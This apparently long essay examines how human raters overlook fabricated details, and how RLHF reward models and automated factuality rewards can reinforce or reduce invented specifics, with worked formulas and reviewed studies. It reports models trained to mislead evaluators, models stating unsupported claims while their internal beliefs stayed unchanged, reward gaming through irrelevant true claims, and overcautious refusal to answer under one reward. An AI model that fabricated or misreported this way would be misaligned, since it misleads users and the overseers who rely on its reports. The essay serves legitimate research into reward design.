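People sometimes prefer a precise estimate even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had people rank estimates of unknown quantities. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) recounts one of these studies, in which participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Only the wider range contained it, but 90% preferred the narrower one.

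Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give their formula as

> L = |t − m| ÷ g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the precision claimed, and the second penalizes vagueness. Yaniv and Foster's model, in which the weight α was 0.74, predicts that people will prefer the estimate with the lower L.

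> 140–150: |159 − 145| ÷ 10 + 0.74 × ln(10) = 1.40 + 1.70 = 3.10
>
> 50–300: |159 − 175| ÷ 250 + 0.74 × ln(250) = 0.06 + 4.09 = 4.15

A precise estimate can still score badly under the formula. An estimate of "130–132" would score about 14.5, because its error is 14 times its width. Raters who knew the truth should therefore be harsh on an exact figure that is badly wrong. But a rater who doesn't know t can't work out the first term, which leaves only the penalty for vagueness, and that always favours the more precise answer. Yaniv and Foster make a related point about forecasters, who get credit for being informative at once but for being accurate only when the truth comes out, and a rater who moves on to the next pair of answers may never learn the truth.

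People may also trust a source more when its answers are precise. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), Yaniv and Foster asked people to imagine being a senator who had received estimates from two aides and later learned the truth. An earlier version of the model predicted which aide participants would rather consult in future.

People are often right to trust a precise answer when it comes from another person. Yaniv and Foster had people estimate 42 quantities and choose how precise to be. Narrower ranges tended to have smaller errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. That relationship doesn't hold for a model that gives exact answers regardless of what it has learned.

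There is also evidence that people value being right more than the United Nations example suggests. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students how much they would pay for forecasts of a share price, starting from $30 for a standard forecast. The students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the actual price, and they cared more about this than about the width of the range. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) likewise proposes that when an outcome falls outside the predicted range, people see the forecast as wrong, not just less accurate. The students may have cared more about accuracy because they imagined their own money was at stake, whereas a rater normally has no such stake in the answer.

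### How many claims a rater would have to check

Even raters who care about accuracy and have a search engine can check only some of an answer's claims. Suppose that an answer makes 20 claims, two of them fabricated, and a rater checks three at random. The chance of missing both fabrications is

> 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 = 0.72

With k checks, the chance is (20 − k)(19 − k) ÷ 380.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing both fabrications |
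|---|---|
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 16 | 3% |

It takes 16 checks to bring the chance below 5%. At two minutes each, that is 32 minutes for one answer, or $8 in wages at the $15 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid. They paid $1 for each answer with citations. Comparing two such answers would take twice as long.

The figures in the table also hold only if checking a fabricated detail always exposes it. If it does so only four times in five, the chance of missing both fabrications rises to 77% with three checks and 35% with ten.

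Raters don't choose which claims to check at random, and this can help or hurt. The reader in the earlier example, who suspects 60% of wrong details and 10% of right ones, would also check about three claims in this answer on average, but would have only a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of missing both fabrications. This helps only if the fabrications arouse suspicion, and plausible ones like the Harlow and Dente trial seldom do.

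Other raters might check the most important claims first, which is sensible if they have time for only a few. An answer with 20 claims may have about four that are vital to the question. If both fabrications are minor details, a rater who uses all three checks on vital claims will miss them.

### Raters with time and sources

Raters do much better when someone gives them the evidence and asks a narrow question. In Liu and colleagues' study, the same people who found the answers helpful then judged that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Three people judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time. They only had to compare a sentence with a page, so they didn't need to know the subject, but their judgements also don't show whether the sentences were true.

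*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) asked raters who had passed a test to find, explain and correct factual errors in summaries. Their pay implies six to ten minutes per summary. They found errors in 71% of the summaries, but their agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

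Agreement was also higher for "extrinsic" errors (0.56), which usually means information that the source doesn't contain, than for "intrinsic" ones (0.19), which distort something the source does contain. A trial that appears nowhere in the source should therefore be easier to agree on than a real trial with a wrong sample size. Both kinds of error are harder to judge in an ordinary chatbot answer, because there is no single text to compare it with, and failing to find a trial online doesn't prove that it never took place.

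These studies show that raters can find unsupported claims, but not how much such claims lower their opinion of an answer. Liu and colleagues could have learned this by asking raters to score usefulness again after judging the citations. If the score had fallen, it would have meant that raters had liked the answer partly because they didn't know about its faults. If it had stayed the same even after they found unsupported claims, it would have meant that they tolerated those claims, and that more time or better sources wouldn't be enough to make their scores reflect invented details.

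## What do missed details do to reward data and to the models trained on it?

One rater's oversight affects only one comparison, but a reward model learns from thousands, so it matters whether raters' oversights tend to favour the same kind of answer. In the earlier example, a rater chooses between two replies about colds, one that cites the invented trial by Harlow and Dente and one that says only that studies generally find no benefit from antibiotics.

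### A worked example

Most reward models rely on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers to the same question have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

> P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The Elo formula is the same function in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

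Suppose, for illustration, that a rater adds 1 unit for a specific detail and subtracts 3 units for a fabrication they notice. Let d be the detection rate, the share of fabrications that raters notice.

1. If the rater misses the fabrication, the specific answer is ahead by 1 unit and wins σ(1) = 73.1% of the time.
2. If the rater notices it, the answer is at 1 − 3 = −2 units and wins σ(−2) = 11.9% of the time.
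3. Over many comparisons, its win rate is w = (1 − d) × 0.731 + d × 0.119.
4. The reward model learns from the choices alone, so it fits the difference in reward that would produce w, which is ln(w ÷ (1 − w)).

With d at 0.3, this gives

> w = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.547
>
> Difference in reward = ln(0.547 ÷ 0.453) = 0.19

| Detection rate | Comparisons the fabricated answer wins | Fitted reward, compared with the honest vague answer |
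|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | +1.00 |
| 0.3 | 55% | +0.19 |
| 0.38 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 36% | −0.56 |
| 1 | 12% | −2.00 |

The break-even rate is (0.731 − 0.5) ÷ (0.731 − 0.119) = 0.38. This is higher than the one third at which a 3-unit penalty would cancel a 1-unit gain on average, because a comparison records which answer lost but not how strongly the rater objected to it. Even if raters rejected every fabrication they noticed, the fabricated answer would still win most comparisons unless they noticed more than 32%. The break-even rate depends more on how much raters like specifics, and would rise to 0.62 if a specific were worth 2 units.

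Real detection rates could be higher or lower than these figures. The earlier studies of readers, doctors and programmers found rates from 29% to 61%, but their tasks differ too much to show which is more likely. In the nearest real comparison, from Wu and Aji, a longer answer with one minor error should win 65% of the points against a short correct one, which equals a lead of about 0.6 units. However, most of the extra text was true, so raters had good reasons to like it.

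### Random errors and one-sided errors

Raters also make mistakes that favour neither kind of answer. Suppose they notice every fabrication but click the wrong button 30% of the time. The fabricated answer should win 12% of comparisons, and now it wins

> 0.7 × 0.119 + 0.3 × 0.881 = 0.35

The honest answer's lead shrinks from 2 units to 0.63, but with enough comparisons the reward model will still learn the right order. Random mistakes can reverse the order only if they affect more than half of the choices.

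Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in four public datasets. With 30% of the choices swapped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They mostly became less confident, with predicted probabilities closer to 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly small decline: a reward model scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 0.76 when half were.

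A missed fabrication, by contrast, always helps the fabricated answer. At a detection rate of 0.3, that answer wins 55% of comparisons. The honest answer would still come out ahead by luck in about one in six samples of 100 comparisons, but almost never in a sample of 10,000. Collecting more judgements from the same raters would therefore make the reward model more likely to rank the fabricated answer higher. Having three raters judge each pair independently and taking the majority vote would raise the fabricated answer's share to 57%.

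Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction about raters who do stressful work. Changes in their state average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and presents no data. Its formula averages win rates over raters' states, much as the worked example averages over cases where raters notice or miss a detail.

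In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a result about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters' choices exactly. Under these assumptions, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the raters' choices do, measured in log-odds. The proof only requires a feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it should apply equally to fabricated details.

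Shapira and colleagues also show how training can enlarge a small difference in reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × difference in reward), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Take a model that invents a specific half of the time and gives a vague answer otherwise, with the difference of 0.19 from the worked example:

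| β | Share of answers with an invented specific after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 87% |

Optimisation can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user states a misconception. For 30% to 40% of these questions, public reward models gave a higher average reward to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased agreement with the user, while on the rest it reduced agreement. So if raters caught most fabrications, the same process would make a model invent less.

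### Why a preference for truth may not be enough

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' first experiment liked genuine answers more often than altered ones, so one could object that training on that feedback should make a model more accurate.

But that experiment compared altered answers with correct ones that were just as specific, not with honest vague ones. In the worked example, too, a true specific does better than an invented one. The rater has no preference between them if the fabrication goes unnoticed, and prefers the true one by 3 units otherwise. At a detection rate of 0.3, the true specific wins

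> 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.953 = 64%

of these comparisons. The same raters would prefer truth to invention and invention to vagueness. A model that knows the size of a real trial would learn to state it. A model that doesn't know can only be vague or invent a number, and the feedback would favour inventing one. An experiment could check this by adding a third version of each answer, correct but without the detail.

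A further difficulty is that the reward model has to recognise inventions in new answers, where no rater has marked them. Suppose that a fifth of the specifics in the training data are invented, that raters catch 60% of those and never doubt a true one, and that the reward model can't tell the two kinds apart. It will give all specifics the same reward, based on their overall win rate:

> 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.364 = 0.66

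That corresponds to a lead of 0.65 units over a vague answer, whether the specifics are true or invented. If raters caught every invented detail, the lead would still be 0.44. More careful raters therefore help only as far as the reward model can learn what they objected to. In the Harlow and Dente example, it would need to have learned that no such trial exists, or be able to look it up.

Reward models detect some factual errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes a set of questions that each have one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models told to make subtle mistakes, while others contained ordinary mistakes. Reward models scored lowest when the set contained only ordinary mistakes, although the overall difference was unclear. If the pattern holds, experiments with planted errors overstate how well reward models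 catch fabricated details in normal use.

### What reward models score highly

The formula alone doesn't show whether reward models actually favour invented specifics. Some of the evidence comes from judge models, which are language models that grade answers directly. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that they gave more credit to answers with citations, numbers and complex terms, which it calls concreteness bias. It also describes a case close to a choice between honest vagueness and invention, in which a user asks for a summary of a text but forgets to include it. A good reply asks for the text or admits uncertainty, but judges tended to prefer replies that summarised an imaginary text.

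Later work describes similar tendencies:

- *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes concreteness in its list of biases to test for, along with a preference for citations regardless of whether the answer is right.
- *BiasScope* (2026) found that the model Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, favoured elaborate answers even when the additions weren't relevant or accurate.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified a taste for redundant elaboration and prestigious wording.
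- *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists "hallucinated supporting details" among the known biases of reward models, citing a study by Wang and colleagues.

Better reward models haven't solved the general problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

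However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were biased towards vague answers over specific ones. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to make them vaguer. Four reward models preferred the vaguer versions much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to prove wrong.

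This is a problem for the worked example, which assumes that specifics earn a reward, because with some reward models they may earn nothing or even lose points. But these vague answers made many broad claims in place of a few precise ones, as in "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". A reward model might score that breadth highly and still give a low score to an answer in which the AI admits it can't name a trial. The human judges preferred specific answers more often, so the example's value of 1 unit for specifics is more plausible for people than for the reward models that imitate them.

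Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these biases in the training data. When only one of two answers used technical jargon, human annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, a slight preference about the size of the fabricated answer's lead at a detection rate of 0.3. The reward models trained on this data scored jargon so highly that their rankings contradicted the human majority on more than half of the test pairs. This doesn't prove that the slight preference in the data caused the strong one in the models, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't dismiss a 55% win rate as harmless.

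Reducing a reward model's bias toward surface features can make the resulting language model more truthful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reduced this bias for formatting and similar features, and truthfulness improved in three of four settings.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes people worse at judging a model's output. They used two small models that are long out of date. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

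Wen and colleagues trained the first model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. The researchers rewarded the programming model automatically for passing two simple tests, because this resembled how people checked programs.

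People then judged whether the outputs were correct, and earned more when their judgments were right. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
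|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

After training, evaluators' approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' output as before, or slightly more, so they weren't trying less hard. The question-answering model had invented evidence before training too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and people found what it invented afterwards more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. The experiment is evidence that training can make invented details more persuasive. It doesn't show that a correct gist lends them credibility,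 because the inventions supported wrong answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute even that much in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The model in training received a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from it, so it could only learn to be persuasive, not to be right.

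Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes, with the full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Training on human preferences made the model more truthful in this case, which is the best reason to doubt that Wen and colleagues' figures describe ordinary training. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluation, so the effect on people's judgement is still unknown. They also consider the underlying risk plausible.

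A reward model that can't see the source can't easily reward truth. Most reward models have this problem with the Harlow and Dente trial, because they score the text of the reply and can't search for its references. Still, the original result seems fragile. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall during training, although with two options it had little room to fall.

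### Claims about things the model doesn't know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a model that lacks a detail. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped customers find a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or did not include this detail. Liang and colleagues compared the model Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

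| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row shows claims the model had no support for, which training made four times as common. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's own beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Those beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so the model could still largely tell what was true but had stopped reporting it. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

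Unverified claims increased by about 56% in the shop, but by only about 9% across a set of 2,400 other scenarios and 4% on political questions. The shop gave the model an unusually strong incentive to make such claims, because the customer hopes for a cheap product with the desired feature. The customer had also asked about that feature, so the false claim was the gist of the answer rather than a detail accompanying a correct gist.

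The result also does not purely reflect human raters' judgments, because the trained models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), which combined simulations with human experiments. *RLHS* also found that people's outcomes improved, and their satisfaction remained high, when evaluators saw a simulation of later consequences before giving feedback. A customer who opens the box learns whether the screen is 8K, but most people who read about an invented trial never get a similar chance to discover the error.

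### Rewards that no human gives

Human oversights can't explain all of this, because fabrication also increases where no human rater is involved. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models before and after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning, and found far more hallucination afterwards on three tests. It attributes part of the problem to rewards that depend only on the final outcome, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. Some of these comparisons used separately published models, which may differ in other ways.

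An automated reward can also reduce fabrication if it checks the facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained the same model with different rewards. Before training, 61.9% of the claims in its long answers were wrong. The share fell to 37.5% with a reward that compared each answer with retrieved documents and gave credit only if it found no error. When the reward came instead from a general judge model without documents, the share rose to 65.4%. That judge is much like a rater with no time to search, so the comparison suggests that access to evidence matters more than whether the judge is a person.

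*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) added labels for factual accuracy to the usual pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. For some of the training pairs, a model rewrote correct answers to include two or three plausible errors, so the method taught Qwen3-8B to prefer true details to invented ones. But the instructions for the automated judge gave vague or incomplete answers the same bad label as fabricated ones. Such labels do not reward a model for giving an honest vague answer instead of an invention that the judge might miss.

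*Features as Rewards* (2026) took its reward from signals inside the model and reduced hallucinations in long answers by 10%. The researchers checked whether the model had done this just by making fewer claims, the easiest way to improve a hallucination score.

These gains may be hard to repeat. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran five methods that use automated rewards to train models to be more factual, and did not fully reproduce the results of any of them. When the researchers applied all five to the same model and tests, almost none of the results were significantly better than the same model's without the extra training.

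The failures mostly came from the rewards. One method, FactGRPO, scores an answer by S ÷ (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. Adding another detail raises the expected score only if the detail is at least 91% likely to be right, so the formula strongly discourages invention. But adding any supported fact raises the score to 11 ÷ 12, whether or not the user wanted it. In the rerun, 36% of this method's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question.

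Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns an average of 3p − 1 points, which is better than declining only when p is above two-thirds. This rewards a model for admitting what it doesn't know, which human comparisons may not do. It can also make a model decline too often. Some training runs ended with the model refusing to answer, and the released version declined most of the questions on SimpleQA, the test of short facts.

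FLAME was the method whose factual gains held up best. It trains on pairs of answers ranked by the share of their claims that are correct. Its developers had reported no loss of helpfulness, with the model winning 51.2% of comparisons against one trained in the usual way, but in the rerun it won 37.7%. The more accurate model may really have been less helpful, or the judge, itself a language model, may have missed details the other model had made up. Either way, a developer who relied on that judge's preferences would have kept the less accurate model.

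## Which ways of collecting judgements catch invented details?

A developer can't tell from a preference comparison why the reply with the Harlow and Dente trial won. Other ways of collecting judgements can show the reason, but each addresses only one or two of the four routes by which people accept an invented detail.

To address carry-over and tolerance, a developer can ask raters to score the gist and the details separately. A rater who noticed the invention but forgave it can then record it in the details score. Carry-over is harder to remove, because a rater who has just approved the advice still has it in mind when judging the trial. Hosking and colleagues found that an overall impression can affect how raters judge facts, so it may be safer to give the details to a second rater who never sees the advice.

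When raters overlook invented details, the developer can ask them about one claim at a time. Someone who doesn't notice that a paragraph wrongly calls Geronimo a Sioux is more likely to catch the error when asked which tribe he belonged to. Raters who don't know the facts need sources or a search engine, and time to use them, because paying closer attention won't help.

### Labels for parts of an answer

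Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers narrow questions about an answer and gave them sources to check it against. The workers saw a question, a small model's answer and passages with the relevant information. They marked text that was irrelevant or repetitive and facts that were wrong or not supported by the passages, and they noted missing information. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers to that question in pairs, and the workers agreed with each other more on the marking than on the comparisons.

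The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The one for facts scored each sentence, so the language model got feedback on the sentence at fault instead of one score for the whole answer. This reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. A reward model trained on the ordinary comparisons predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Human evaluators also found fewer factual errors after training with the separate rewards than after training on comparisons. However, more than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in the direct answer to the question, so the study mostly shows that such labels catch a wrong gist.

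Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, collected preferences without human labels. They had a model write ten short biographies of each person, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia automatically. In each pair of biographies, they marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, then trained the model on those preferences. For Llama-1, errors per biography fell from 12.2 to 3.8, while correct facts rose from 13.8 to 14.8. People hired to check the results also found a large improvement.

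A second version needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, put that question to the model 20 times and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, while an invented detail may change each time, as Kalai's birthday did. This version cut errors further, to 2.9 per biography, but it also reduced correct facts to 10.6.

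Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used one reward for following instructions and another for facts, and applied the second only to requests that needed factual answers. Ordinary preference training, which lacked the second reward, raised correct facts per biography from 21.1 to 24.6 but also raised errors from 26.8 to 35.0. With their full method, the model produced 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 errors.

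Lin and colleagues also found that accurate training examples can make a model less accurate. In a pilot study, they trained a small model to favour biographies written using retrieved documents over biographies written without them. The biographies written using documents were more accurate, but errors in the model's own biographies rose from about 24 to 35. This probably happened because the examples contained facts the model hadn't learned, which trained it to state similar details whether or not it had a basis for them. Training on expert-written answers full of precise references could cause the same problem.

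Scoring whole answers can also reinforce invented details. If the reply about colds beats a worse one, training makes the invented trial more likely along with the correct advice. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling each sentence as correct or incorrect. Training then reinforces only the correct sentences in the preferred answer and discourages only the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

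### One factuality reward, step by step

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim checks as a reward during reinforcement learning. Applied to the reply about colds, their method would work roughly like this:

1. The model in training writes four answers to the question.
2. Another model splits each answer into claims. The reply has about seven, three about colds and antibiotics and four about the trial.
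3. A program searches Google for each claim, and a model decides whether the results support it. Suppose it accepts the three medical claims and rejects the four about the trial.
4. A judge model decides whether the answer is better than one from the model before training.
5. The program calculates the reward.
6. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

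The reward is

> R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

The first term is the FactGRPO formula again, where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail, and W is 1 if the judge prefers the answer and 0 otherwise. In the main version, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1, so the reward was the share of supported claims plus a small bonus if the judge preferred the answer.

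| Reply | Supported claims | All claims | F ÷ (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, invented trial | 3 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Correct advice, no trial | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Correct advice, real trial described correctly | 7 | 7 | 0.88 |

The judge's approval adds at most 0.1, so the reply with the invented trial still scores below the vague answer, even if the judge finds it more convincing. In the earlier example of human comparisons, raters who missed most of the inventions ranked the invented trial above the vague answer. If the four claims about the trial are either all right or all wrong, mentioning it raises the expected reward only when the probability p that they are right is above 75%, because the expected reward is 0.375 + 0.5p with the trial and 0.75 without it.

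Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way. On average across six tests, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A stronger judge preferred the new answers to the old ones 54.4% of the time.

The judge's bonus was essential. Without it, the share of supported claims was slightly higher, at 69.7%, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. When the reward included detail but not the judge, 74.5% of claims were supported and the new answers won 36.9% of comparisons. The model had learned to add true statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it said it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

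*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had little success with this method, but its rerun used only a tenth of the original training. Its check of the automated verifier gave a more worrying result. Two people independently labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, the verifier was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The verifier marks true claims as false when its search can't confirm them, so a reward based on it penalises some accurate but obscure details as if the model had invented them.

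### How to stop a model from saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a checklist for each question to measure how much a model leaves out when it earns rewards only for supported claims. The checklist lists required points, which earn up to 0.8, and optional points, which earn the remaining 0.2 only once the answer covers all the required ones. These are the results for one small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with different rewards:

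| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what was asked. A second model's answers shrank even more, from 19.4 claims to 8.6. Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect. Only the mixed reward improved both support and coverage, as well as performance on other kinds of task, for both models. Even so, nearly three-quarters of Qwen3-4B's answers contained an unsupported sentence.

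The formula for the mixed reward suggests one reason:

> R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

G is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is the checklist score, and W is 1 if the answer beats one from the original model. An answer loses half a point for its first unsupported sentence and nothing more for a second. An invented detail could even raise C. If the checklist for the question about colds required evidence from a trial, the mention of Harlow and Dente would appear to provide it.

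*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a way to avoid that last problem in customer support. It compares rewards for a support agent that learns from human operators' replies. Rewarding only precision reduced hallucinations but made answers more evasive. Rewarding coverage of everything the operators said substantially increased hallucinations, partly because operators knew things that weren't in the agent's evidence. The researchers therefore counted only the operators' claims that the agent's evidence supported. This also avoids the problem in Lin and colleagues' pilot study, where a model learned to state facts it had no access to.

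The trade-off also appears in image descriptions. When *SARGO* (2026) removed one safeguard from the reward it used to train models, their hallucination score fell from 3.9 to 1.7. But the descriptions became extremely short, and their coverage of what was in the images fell from 76.2 to 58.0.

Another approach is to let a model say "I don't know" without penalty. The all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* penalizes only contradictions with retrieved documents, so that answer gets the full reward. On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because the model declined more often. When it had to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge.

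The model kept nearly the same number of correct claims, even though this reward should, in principle, also make long answers shorter. If a detail has a 90% chance of passing the check, adding it multiplies the expected reward by 0.9, so adding details never raises the expected reward. A penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour probably helped it keep those claims, as did stopping training before other skills declined too far.

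A reward that punishes only contradictions can miss invented details. No document contradicts the Harlow and Dente trial, because the trial never took place and nobody wrote about it, so the checker would probably not flag it. The training did still reduce unsupported claims overall.

### Do highlights and AI fact-checks help people?

A developer who still wants human judgements could show raters which details are doubtful. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes small classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal signals as it writes and highlight names, dates and citations it has probably invented. The probes need no search, so they could flag Harlow and Dente even though there is nothing to find. They are less suited to errors that connect real things wrongly, such as a false finding attributed to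 a real trial.

The best probes caught about 70% of invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones. The labels used for those figures also contain errors. They came from a language model with web search. In a test set, the model found 80.6% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. When it answered that it had insufficient information about an item, the researchers counted that item as hallucinated.

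If 5% of details are wrong, such a probe would flag almost three true details for every invented one. The implied truth effect could also make raters trust the unflagged details too much.

Accurate highlights don't necessarily help either. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the facts were wrong. Depending on the group, the wrong facts were left unmarked, highlighted, removed, or replaced with vaguer wording. Another group saw the correct facts highlighted instead. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could consult Wikipedia.

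| Treatment of wrong facts | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia link |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% |
| Removed | 86% | 59% |
| Made vague | 90% | 56% |

The highlights marked only facts that human checkers had found to be wrong, yet people who saw them did no better than people who saw the plain text. They scored lower and opened the link less often, though neither difference was statistically significant. If the drop in link opening is real, they may have treated the highlights as a substitute for checking.

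Removing wrong facts or making them vague worked significantly better than highlighting them. Part of that advantage came from the test itself, because false statements were easier to reject when they no longer appeared in the edited biography. Hiding doubtful details may suit ordinary readers, but it doesn't work for collecting labels because raters can't mark invented details they never see.

A model could also write a critique explaining what is wrong with an answer. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on something similar, in which 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT or by people. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline,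 and the other half said whether they would share it.

ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but its fact-checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap between belief in true and false headlines was 4.5 percentage points smaller with these fact-checks than without any, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks widened the gap by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT could offer little help with true headlines because it confirmed only three of the 20, labelling four false and the rest uncertain.

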